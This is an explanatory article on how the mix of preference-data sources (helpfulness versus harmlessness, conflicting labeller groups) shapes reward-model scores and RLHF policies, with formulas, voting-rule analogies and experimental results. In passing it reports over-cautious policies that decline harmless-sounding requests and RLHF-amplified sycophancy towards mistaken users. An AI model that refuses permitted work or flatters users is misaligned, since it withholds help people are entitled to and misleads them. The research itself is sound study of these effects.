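# How the mix of preference data shapes the values a reward model learns

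## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to mix preference data?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like the response. Chatbot developers use these scores to train the language models that write the responses. They do this because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The reward model learns from many thousands of these picks to score any answer, including answers no person has read. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

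Preference data rarely comes from one place. A developer might combine a dataset in which people favored helpful answers with another in which they marked down dangerous ones. A source is a set of preferences collected in one way, and a mixture is the sources together with their proportions. Sources can reflect preferences for different and even conflicting things, so the proportions help determine which responses the reward model scores highly.

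### Where comparisons come from

Each training example is a comparison, made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected an early set of comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the reward model should favour the reply they did not pick. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

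Preference pairs can also come from rankings, ratings or automatic checks. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes datasets that pair the top-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one, and mathematics datasets that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Many teams use a language model instead of human labellers to judge responses. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

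A comparison holds less information than it seems to. Anthropic's crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The label is only relative, so both responses may be wrong. People also disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

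### From comparisons to scores

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model (the base model) and swaps its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, for one that outputs a single number. Training then relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952: the probability that people prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. For one comparison the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

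−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the other response, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for response y. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) converts a score difference d into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. This loss is still a standard choice. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses it on data that it describes as noisy and often labelled by language models.

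If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss sets how strongly a comparison changes the model, and it is about seven times as steep when the preferred response is 2 points behind as when it is 2 points ahead. A source the model already predicts well therefore has little further influence on training, whatever its share of the data.

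Only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself. The gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one response to the other. Bai and colleagues compared these predictions with the actual rate of human preference and found a very good match for models trained on helpfulness data alone. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

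### From scores to a trained policy

The language model that learns from the scores is called the policy. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text for which the scores are no longer reliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy π is trained to maximise

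E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, π_ref is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues write out the exact solution to this problem. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. If one response scores d higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(d/β). With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about seven. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a small, consistent lean in the scores could become a large lean in behaviour.

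Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO then substitutes the remaining log-ratio term for r in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Mixing sources raises the same questions for DPO as for a separate reward model.

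### Three ways to set the proportions

Formally, training on a mixture of k sources minimises a weighted sum of losses:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₖLₖ(θ)

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, Lᵢ is the average loss over the comparisons in source i, and the weights wᵢ are the proportions, which add up to 1. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, write the sum slightly differently, with a multiplier αᵢ on the *total* loss of each source. In that form, a source with nᵢ comparisons has a proportion in line with αᵢ × nᵢ. Leaving every multiplier at 1 is therefore a choice of weights as well: it makes each source count according to its size.

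Suppose source A has 90,000 comparisons and source B has 10,000.

*Pooling* combines all the comparisons into one dataset, which gives a 90/10 mixture. The size of a source often reflects budget or timing more than importance. Anthropic's first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, its second produced 52,000 and 2,000, and its third produced 22,000 and none. Helpfulness comparisons make up 51% of the first round but 73% of all three rounds pooled.

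*Sampling* draws from each source at a chosen rate. At equal rates the mixture is 50/50, but because B is a ninth the size of A, each B comparison comes up nine times as often as each A comparison. Temperature sampling, a common way to set intermediate rates, raises each source's size to the power 1/τ before computing the shares. With τ = 2, a 90/10 split becomes 75/25.

*Loss weighting* keeps the pooled data and multiplies the loss of every B comparison by 9. The 10,000 B comparisons then have the same total weight as the 90,000 from A, so the expected loss is again a 50/50 mix of the two sources.

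| Method | Share of A / B | Average uses of each A item in 100,000 draws | Average uses of each B item | Loss multiplier on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 90 / 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal sampling | 50 / 50 | 0.56 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss weighting | 50 / 50 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Equal sampling and loss weighting have the same objective, up to an overall scale, but can produce different models because training uses small random batches. With equal sampling, a batch of 64 contains about 32 comparisons from B. With loss weighting, it contains about six, each counted nine times. About half of the update then comes from those six examples, so B's influence changes a lot if a batch happens to contain three or ten instead.

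*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that loss weighting and sampling are equivalent when every update uses the full dataset, and that with random batches weighting gives updates at least as noisy as sampling does. For the 90/10 example, the quantity the paper uses to track this noise is about 2.8 under loss weighting and 1 under equal sampling. In the paper's experiments, models learned faster with sampling, but heavy oversampling also made them overfit the small source, meaning that they began to memorise it. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. The experiments used translation models, with the large source up to 93 times the size of the small one, so the gap between the methods should be narrower at 9 to 1. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) found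 the same advantage for sampling in regression and classification problems.

Evidence from preference data is more limited. Corrado and colleagues trained policies with DPO on 10,000 safety comparisons plus ten copies of a 250-item coding set, treating each copy as a separate source. One version of their algorithm adjusted how often it sampled each source during training. The other sampled all eleven sources equally and adjusted their loss weights instead. The weighted version trained on only about 1,136 safety comparisons in a full run and peaked at 90% non-toxic output, while the sampling version quickly came close to 100%. The setup was designed to expose the problem, and the weights also changed during training, so the result shows that the choice of method can matter, but not how much it usually matters.

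It is unclear how much a small source can be repeated in training without causing overfitting. The InstructGPT team found that their reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs from each ranking into one dataset, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models and found that a second pass over the data sometimes helps.

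### Changing the share and adding data are different experiments

Two experiments that raise B's share of the data are easily confused. One holds the total fixed and changes the mix, say from 9,000 A comparisons and 1,000 B to 5,000 of each. The other keeps all the A data and adds more B, say 90,000 A comparisons throughout while B grows from 10,000 to 90,000. Both raise B from 10% to 50%, but they support different conclusions. With a fixed total, accuracy on A may fall because B pushes the model toward different preferences, or because 4,000 A comparisons were removed. With added data, accuracy on B may rise because its share went up, or because the model has 80,000 more examples. Changing the loss weights on an unchanged dataset avoids both problems but makes updates noisier, as described above.

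In experiments by Malik and colleagues, share and size changed together. They trained on two public mixes, Tulu (270,000 comparisons, labelled by the language model GPT-4o) and Skywork (80,000 comparisons, which its makers selected from existing datasets). With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base model, the best reward model averaged 69.4 on their benchmark when trained on Tulu, 70.5 when trained on Skywork and 72.8 when trained on both. Cutting down either dataset made results worse. Skywork made up 23% of the combined data. The gain isn't evidence that 23% is a good proportion, because the combined model also had more data than the others.

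### What "values" means for a reward model

A reward model's values, as the term is used here, are its systematic tendencies to score some kinds of responses above others. The term doesn't imply beliefs or intentions. If a model reliably scores a polite refusal above a risky answer, or a long answer above a short one, that tendency is part of its values, whether or not anyone wanted it.

The most direct measure of a reward model is held-out accuracy, the fraction of comparisons kept out of training for which it gives the preferred response the higher score. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose judgements they had trained on and 69.6% on new ones. These figures are better than they look because the labellers often disagreed with each other, which limits the accuracy a model can reach. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on several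 older test sets at 60 to 70% for this reason.

Benchmarks try to get around the disagreement by using pairs with a checkable better answer:

- RewardBench measures accuracy on such pairs in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2 covers six domains and mostly asks for the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%.
- RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tests whether a model catches subtle errors even when the wrong response is longer or better formatted.

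Average scores on these benchmarks can hide the effects of a mixture. The Tulu and Skywork models above scored about one point apart overall, but the Tulu model led by 13 points on factuality and the Skywork model led by 16 on staying on topic.

Both kinds of test need a right answer, or at least a label, and many questions of value have neither, so researchers use probes for those. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary (each a word or piece of a word) as the answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It then compared how highly the models ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and words about communion, such as "love" and "family". *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted reward models' scores for the possible answers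 to opinion-survey questions into a distribution of opinions and measured how closely it matched the answers of different demographic groups. On one dataset, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across seven reward models, where 1 is a perfect match.

Probes can reveal leanings that accuracy does not, but their one-word answers and survey options look little like the full responses that reward models train on. A leaning found in a probe is a reason to look for it in longer answers, where it may not appear.

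## What does one reward model learn when its sources disagree?

Suppose two sources both contain judgements of the same pair of responses, A and B. Labellers in source 1 choose A 90% of the time, and labellers in source 2 choose A 20% of the time. If source 1 supplies a share p of the pooled judgements on this pair, the fraction that favour A is

q = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

The reward model's input doesn't show which source a label came from, so training can only adjust a single gap d, A's score minus B's. If q is the fraction of the pooled labels that prefer A, the average loss on the pair is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d). The slope of this loss, σ(d) − q, is zero when σ(d) = q, so the learned gap is the log-odds of the pooled fraction, log(q/(1 − q)).

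| Share of source 1 | Pooled labels favouring A | Learned gap (A minus B) | Average of the two specialists' gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | −0.99 | −1.03 |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 83% | 1.59 | 1.84 |

A specialist model trains on only one source. The source 1 specialist would learn a gap of 2.20, and the source 2 specialist would learn a gap of −1.39. The last column averages the two gaps, weighted by each source's share.

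The learned gap changes sign at p = 3/7, or about 43%. Near that point, small changes in the share change a policy a lot. Going from 40% to 50% moves the gap by only 0.28, but with β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of A against B rise from 0.45 to 7.4 times the starting model's odds.

The same reasoning applies to a general trait such as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a single statistic of the labeller population, which measures how far labellers favour responses that affirm the user's stated view, determines whether the learned reward favours agreeing with a mistaken user or correcting them. If one source leans towards agreement and another leans against it, their shares of the data can determine which behaviour the reward favours.

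At a 40% share, the pooled model scores B above A, although the average of the specialists' gaps favours A. Pooling averages probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1 however strongly people feel, so a source with a 10% share can move the pooled fraction by at most 10 percentage points. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Nine people in ten mildly prefer response 2, valuing it at 1 and response 1 at 0.5. The tenth finds response 2 offensive and values it at −10, against 0.5 for response 1. Response 1 has the higher average value, but 56% of pooled labels favour response 2, so response 2 gets the higher score. Response 1 has the higher average value once the offended group makes up about 5% of the population, but it gets the higher score only once that group supplies about 20% of the labels.

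A learned gap near zero may also mean either that everyone is indifferent or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a case like this to prove that comparisons alone can't always recover average value. In one population, half the people value a response at 3 and half at −1, and everyone values the alternative at 0. In another, the two halves value the response at 1 and −3, and the alternative is still at 0. Both populations produce a 50/50 split in the labels, although the first response is better on average in one and worse in the other. No algorithm given only the labels can tell them apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that recovering the mix of labeller types takes rankings of three or more responses, and that developers lose this information when they split rankings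 into anonymous pairs.

These impossibility results apply to anonymous labels. A developer who combines public datasets usually knows which dataset each comparison came from, and loses that information only when they train one model on the pooled data.

### With three or more options, pooling follows the Borda count

A reward model has to score all the possible responses to a prompt on one scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions a source gave its labellers. They proved that when labels with different hidden contexts are pooled, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the score used in a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen pooled label ranks it above another response, averaged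 over the other responses.

The proof starts from the slope of the loss, as in the two-response case. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each option's score is zero, which requires (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores)

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a beats c)

for every option a, with the sums running over all the other options c. The left side is the total win rate that the scores predict for a, and the right side is its actual total win rate. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the actual totals.

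The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options equally likely to be compared and the same mix of labellers judging each pair. It also assumes that training can set each option's score freely, and that either the penalty on large scores or the data themselves ensure that a best set of scores exists. No real reward model meets all these conditions. Shirali and colleagues relaxed the condition that all pairs are equally likely and extended the result to DPO. If some responses appear more often than others, the count weights each rival by how often it appears.

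Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data in which the options were the numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number, while an option above 0.8 was equally likely to be worth double its number or nothing. Average value therefore rose steadily from 0 to 1, but the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and fell sharply at 0.8. The Borda count ranks the gamble worth 1 on average level with a sure option worth 0.45.

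A three-option example shows what the theorem means for shares. Labellers in source 1, which has share p, rank A over B over C, while those in source 2 rank B over C over A.

- A beats B with probability p and C with probability p, so its count is p.
- B beats A with probability 1 − p and always beats C, so its count is 1 − p/2.
- C beats A with probability 1 − p and never beats B, so its count is (1 − p)/2.

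A comes first only if p is greater than 2/3. When p is 60%, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, but solving the equations above gives B the highest score, 0.31 above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that people choose B over A 58% of the time, when the actual figure is 40%. The prediction is wrong because a single scale can't reproduce all three percentages, and B wins every comparison with C, which raises its score. Without any comparisons involving C, A would score above B whenever source 1's share was above one half.

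This is sometimes a compromise that respects the minority's stronger feelings. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also constructed a case in which the option with both majority support and the highest average value loses. In it, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value B at 3 and the rest at 1; and everyone values C at 2. A beats each rival 60% of the time, and its average value of 6 is more than twice B's. B still ranks first because it beats C 90% of the time.

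### How large a share does a source need?

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, used the Borda theorem to find how large a group's share must be before the learned ranking matches that group's ranking on every pair. If each group has a strict ranking, their proof reduces to comparing weights for any two options. Each group's preference between the two has a weight equal to the group's share times (1 + the number of options it ranks between them). In the example above, source 1 ranks A directly above B, so its preference for A has weight p. Source 2 ranks B above A with C between them, so its preference for B has weight 2(1 − p). The learned ranking puts A above B if p is greater than 2(1 − p), which gives the same threshold as before, p > 2/3.

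Lin and Brown's general condition is that a group's ranking prevails if its share satisfies

p > (n − 1)/(m + n)

Here n is the number of options, and m is the smallest number of options that this group ranks between any two whose order the groups disagree on. When m = 0, the threshold is 2/3 with three options and 9/10 with ten. It falls to 1/2 only if the groups disagree solely about the order of this group's best and worst options.

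The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers the worst case, in which every other group ranks a disputed pair in the opposite order and puts all the remaining options in between. If the disputed options are neighbours in everybody's ranking, a bare majority is enough. The guaranteed threshold approaches 100% as the number of options grows, so the theorem can't supply a usable number for a language model, which could write any of countless responses. But it does show that the outcome also depends on how many options each source ranks between the disputed pair. If the three-option example gains seven more responses much like C, which both sources rank next to C, source 2 has eight responses between B and A. Source 1 then needs 90% of the labels for its order of A and B to prevail, even though neither source has changed how it ranks the original three options.

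The winner also depends on how often each response appears. Suppose A and B appear equally often in the three-option example, and C makes up a fraction c of all the responses labellers see. Under the weighted count of Shirali and colleagues, source 1 then needs a share above (1 + c)/2 for its favourite to win, so a 60% share is enough only if C makes up less than 20% of responses. A dataset that pairs good responses with many weak ones may therefore produce a different winner from one that pairs responses of similar quality, even if the same people labelled both.

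In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's frequency from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. The head-to-head vote between those two is almost tied, at 49.8% to 50.2%, so this is close to the most sensitive case possible. They also give a less sensitive example based on 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four answers. The Borda count put the third answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average value. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared also changed the Borda winner. The example shows that real disagreements can produce these effects, but survey answers are only a rough substitute for chatbot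 responses, and they chose the question to illustrate the point.

Comparisons with a third response can also help a small group. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a population in which a large majority values response c at 1, response a slightly above 0 and response b at 0, while a tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons that involve a or b are against c. The majority almost always chooses c, so its labels barely separate a from b, but the minority's votes for b over c do separate them. Suppose the majority values a at 0.2, people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and c appears 150 times as often as either of the others. A minority of 3% is then enough to put b's score above a's, even though a's average value is about six times b's and people who compare the two directly choose a 71%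 of the time. The error does no harm if the policy can write c, but it does if the starting model almost never writes c and the penalty for moving away from that model keeps c rare, because the policy must then choose between a and b.

Lin and Brown used simulated robots to test the effect of an imbalance. In one task, most simulated users wanted the robot to stand still and the rest wanted it to move fast, with the majority supplying ten times as much data. As predicted, the learned reward was higher for standing still. Policies trained on a mix of this reward and a new task's reward also did worse than policies trained the same way but with a reward learned from equal shares. The experiment compared only equal shares with a ten-to-one split, so it confirms the direction of the effect but does not locate the threshold.

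### When the shares should matter little

If every source prefers one response to another, changing the proportions of the mix cannot reverse that order. Lin and Brown prove this for unlimited data. It follows from the Borda count, because a response that every group ranks above another also does at least as well against every rival. In their robot tasks, all the users wanted to avoid unsafe states, and the learned reward put safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour even with the ten-to-one split. The proportions still affect the size of the gap between the two rewards. If 90% of one source's labels and 60% of another's favour A, the learned gap lies between 0.41 and 2.20, depending on the mixture.

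Sources can also disagree without interfering if they disagree about different prompts. Suppose longer answers win 90% of the time in a source of coding questions and 20% of the time in a source of trivia questions. A reward model that takes the prompt into account can learn a gap of 2.20 in favour of length on coding questions and 1.39 against it on trivia. Each source's part of the loss is then at its minimum, and changing the parts' positive weights doesn't move those minimums. The two-source calculation that opened this section applies instead to a cruder model with a single setting for length on all prompts. Whether that model rewards long or short answers everywhere depends on the proportions of the two sources.

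Each source's share of the data should therefore matter little when the sources cover different prompts, the model can tell those prompts apart, and it has the capacity to fit both patterns. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) builds the last condition into its definition of conflict, which depends on the regularisation scheme, meaning the penalties that keep a model simple. Two preferences conflict if satisfying both adds such a large penalty that a model satisfying only one is more likely. Two datasets could thus conflict for a small or heavily regularised model but not for a larger one.

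Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into this kind of separation when they tried to study the conflict between Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The two sets of prompts were so different that their reward models, built on a language model with seven billion parameters, could identify the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. To bring out the conflict, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. Results from the relabelled data show what happens when sources conflict, but probably overstate how much the original helpfulness and harmlessness data do.

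Between complete overlap and complete separation, the share that counts is the local one. For prompts that the model treats as similar to x, it is

p(x) = w₁f₁(x) / (w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x))

where w₁ and w₂ are the overall proportions and fᵢ(x) is the fraction of source i's comparisons that fall on such prompts. Imagine that questions about drug doses make up 0.1% of source 1 and 2% of source 2. In a 50/50 mixture, source 1 supplies about 5% of the signal on those questions. If labellers disagree about them as they did in the opening example, source 1 has to reach a local share of 3/7 to change the outcome, and for that it needs about 94% of the whole mixture. A developer who tried 30%, 50% and 70% would see no reversal on drug questions and might conclude that the proportions don't matter.

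On prompts unlike any in either source, the scores depend on which patterns the model extends, because no label determines them. Sources that are compatible on their own prompts can still conflict here. A medical question resembles a coding question in some ways and a trivia question in others, so whether a long answer scores well may depend on which source did more to shape the model's general features. The theorems above don't cover this case because they treat each prompt's options separately. Real training also stops after a limited amount of data, so a source with a very small share may not noticeably affect the scores, even on its own prompts.

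### A voting rule nobody chose, or an average of noisy judgements?

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that individual comparisons resemble votes and that training resembles a rule for counting them. On this view, a developer who pools sources has adopted the Borda rule, usually without deciding to. An alternative is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat head to head and needs only the same pairwise percentages. In the three-option example, with source 1 at 60%, it would put A first. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that looks for a policy no other policy beats head to head, would also choose A.

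On this view, collecting preference data is like running an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts the comparison protocol, the labellers' instructions and the set of responses shown as parts of "ballot design". Labellers can also game the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the labellers in source 1, with their 60% share, pretend to rank A over C over B. The counts become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A wins. Paid crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but a group that cares about a chatbot's politics might. The people who build a dataset can produce a similar effect through their choice of which responses to compare, even if every labeller answers honestly.

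Gölz and colleagues calculated how much the rule can reduce average value. They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, the response that pooled training ranks first has at least 1/6.4 of the best achievable average value. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee better than about 1/2.5, and Nash learning achieves that. These bounds hold when nothing ties the policy to its starting model. With the usual penalty for moving away from that model, pooled training's worst case is much worse, as in the example of the 3% minority. These worst-case results don't show how much value a typical mixture loses.

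One defence of pooling is that labellers are mostly trying to judge the same thing and making mistakes, which averaging removes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a version of this. If each option has a true average value, and hidden context only adds noise with the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. They also see some merit in reducing the influence of strong preferences, since a system that gave full weight to the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

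The reply depends on the noise being the same for every option. Ordinary carelessness pushes a labeller's choices towards 50/50 but not past it. It can turn a 90% preference for A into 60%, but not into the 20% seen in source 2. The labellers in source 2 must therefore be applying a different standard or making a systematic error, such as favouring longer responses. If one group was asked for the most helpful response and the other for the least harmful, their standards differ by design. If both groups followed the same instructions, noise is a more plausible explanation but still needs checking.

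*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of annotators who had judged the same items. The pools disagreed substantially on individual items, and even two experts judging the same item disagreed about half the time. Yet both pools ranked six models in exactly the same order, as one would expect if most of the disagreement were noise that averages out. But the rankings matched largely because there were so few models. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with probability 0.86. Averaging seems to recover large differences in quality much more reliably than small ones, and a reward model often has to separate responses of similar quality.

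Replacing the Borda count with average value wouldn't remove the choice of proportions. Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted average of the groups' values is the only well-defined way to combine them, because comparisons determine each group's values only up to a constant. They recommend weighting every person equally, which is a natural choice for a population of users, but it is much less clear what that would mean for a dataset of coding problems and a dataset of safety judgements. Learning such an average also takes information that pooled labels lack. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons from the same labeller to correct DPO, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long people take to choose.

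The two views imply different effects from changing the mixture. If the sources are noisy readings of one standard, then with enough data a change should widen or narrow the score gaps between responses without changing their order. But the order should reverse at some point if the sources apply different standards to prompts that the model can't tell apart. Researchers have tested this most directly with helpfulness and harmlessness data.

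## What changes as the share of harmlessness data rises?

In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran the oldest and most complete experiment on this question. They trained reward models on eleven mixtures of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, the amount of harmlessness data available. They repeated the experiment on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and measured accuracy on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

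Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on some of each could do well on both. For the large models, average accuracy over the two test sets changed sharply near the two ends of the range and very little in between. For the small models, it rose gradually to a peak in the middle. The exact split therefore mattered a good deal for the small models, but little for the large ones as long as the training data included some of each kind.

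### Why accuracy fell below chance

A model that had learned nothing about helpfulness would get about half the helpfulness comparisons right, because its scores would be unrelated to the labels. If a model gets only 30% right, picking the response it scores *lower* would be right 70% of the time. Accuracy well below half therefore means that the model has learned to detect something that matters for helpfulness, but rewards the opposite of what the helpfulness labellers wanted.

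Willingness to answer is the value most likely to change. In the helpfulness data the better reply usually helped, while in the harmlessness data it often declined. A model trained only on harmlessness data can learn to score declining highly everywhere, because its training includes no case where declining is wrong. Workers collecting the harmlessness data also continued each conversation with the more harmful reply, so a model learns more from the data about bad behaviour than about good answers. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a policy that was both helpful and harmless, and their policies were over-cautious.

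The two test sets contain different prompts, so the result doesn't show that the two groups of workers disagreed about any particular response. Bai and colleagues guess that their mixed models first classify the prompt and then score the response by the matching standard. If so, a lopsided mixture should affect larger models less, because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. The large models' nearly flat curves fit this guess.

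Siththaranjan and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their models, as described earlier. In a separate experiment that bears on the role of model size, Bai and colleagues built a detector that measures how far a model's internal activations for a prompt are from those typical of helpfulness prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the best detector built without harmful examples picked out the harmlessness prompt about 85% of the time, using the 52-billion-parameter model. With ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 94% for that model and reached 86% for the 13-million-parameter one. Larger models carry a clearer signal of the prompt's type, though even the smallest has a usable one. The detector can't show whether a reward model uses that signal when it scores a response.

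In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) examined what a model learns when prompt type and standard always go together. They used Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of Anthropic's data, which adds labels by the opposite standard. Their reward models were small networks that took as input text representations from Llama 3 8B and a marker for the standard to apply. They kept each standard at half of the 30,000 training comparisons and varied only how often the standard matched the prompt type.

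When the standard always matched the prompt, as in the original data, the simplest network got 64% of matching test cases right but only 55% of mismatched ones, such as judging the helpfulness of replies to a provocation. Two more elaborate designs reached 68% on matching cases and about 54% on mismatched ones. When the standard matched the prompt only half the time, the simplest network scored about 60% on both kinds of test, and the best design scored 66% on matching cases and 64% on mismatched ones.

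So a model trained on the original data seems to learn what to reward on each of two kinds of prompt, rather than learning helpfulness and harmlessness as standards it can apply to any prompt. That is enough for high accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same two datasets, which is all the 2022 sweep measured. But the model may misjudge responses to a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

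### How much does model size help?

Because the 2022 sweep held the total number of comparisons fixed, each step towards harmlessness also removed 4,200 helpfulness comparisons, which could itself have lowered accuracy. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula relating accuracy to data size in models trained only on helpfulness data. Judging roughly from that formula, halving the helpfulness data should lower accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and cutting it to a tenth should lower it by about 3.5 points. Missing data therefore can't explain accuracy far below chance, but it could explain a small decline in the middle of the range.

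A second experiment avoids the problem by changing the loss weights instead of the data. Bai and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. If they used the data from the first two rounds of collection, as they did for most of their results, they had about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the multipliers correspond to harmlessness shares of about 31%, 48%, 58%, 65% and 82%. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 percentage points in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model.

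Average accuracy on the two test sets was higher with a multiplier of 2 or 3 than with 1. Those multipliers give a roughly even split between helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the average counts both test sets equally, which favours such a split. A developer who cared three times as much about helpfulness as harmlessness would weight the tests accordingly and might prefer a multiplier of 1.

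Better recognition of prompts may not be the only reason that large models cope with mixed data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random fraction of HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data. This is like mixing in data with exactly the opposite preferences about the same prompts, so recognising the type of prompt doesn't help. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between the better and worse responses halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, compared with about 33% in a model with two billion parameters. The two models also differ in architecture, so size may not explain the whole difference.

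### A detailed study of one mixture

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked more closely at what a mixed model learns. They started with six small base models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three from the SmolLM2 family and three from GPT-2. From each base model they trained a helpfulness specialist, a harmlessness specialist and a combined model, using three random seeds for each, which gave 54 reward models in all. They tested them on tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

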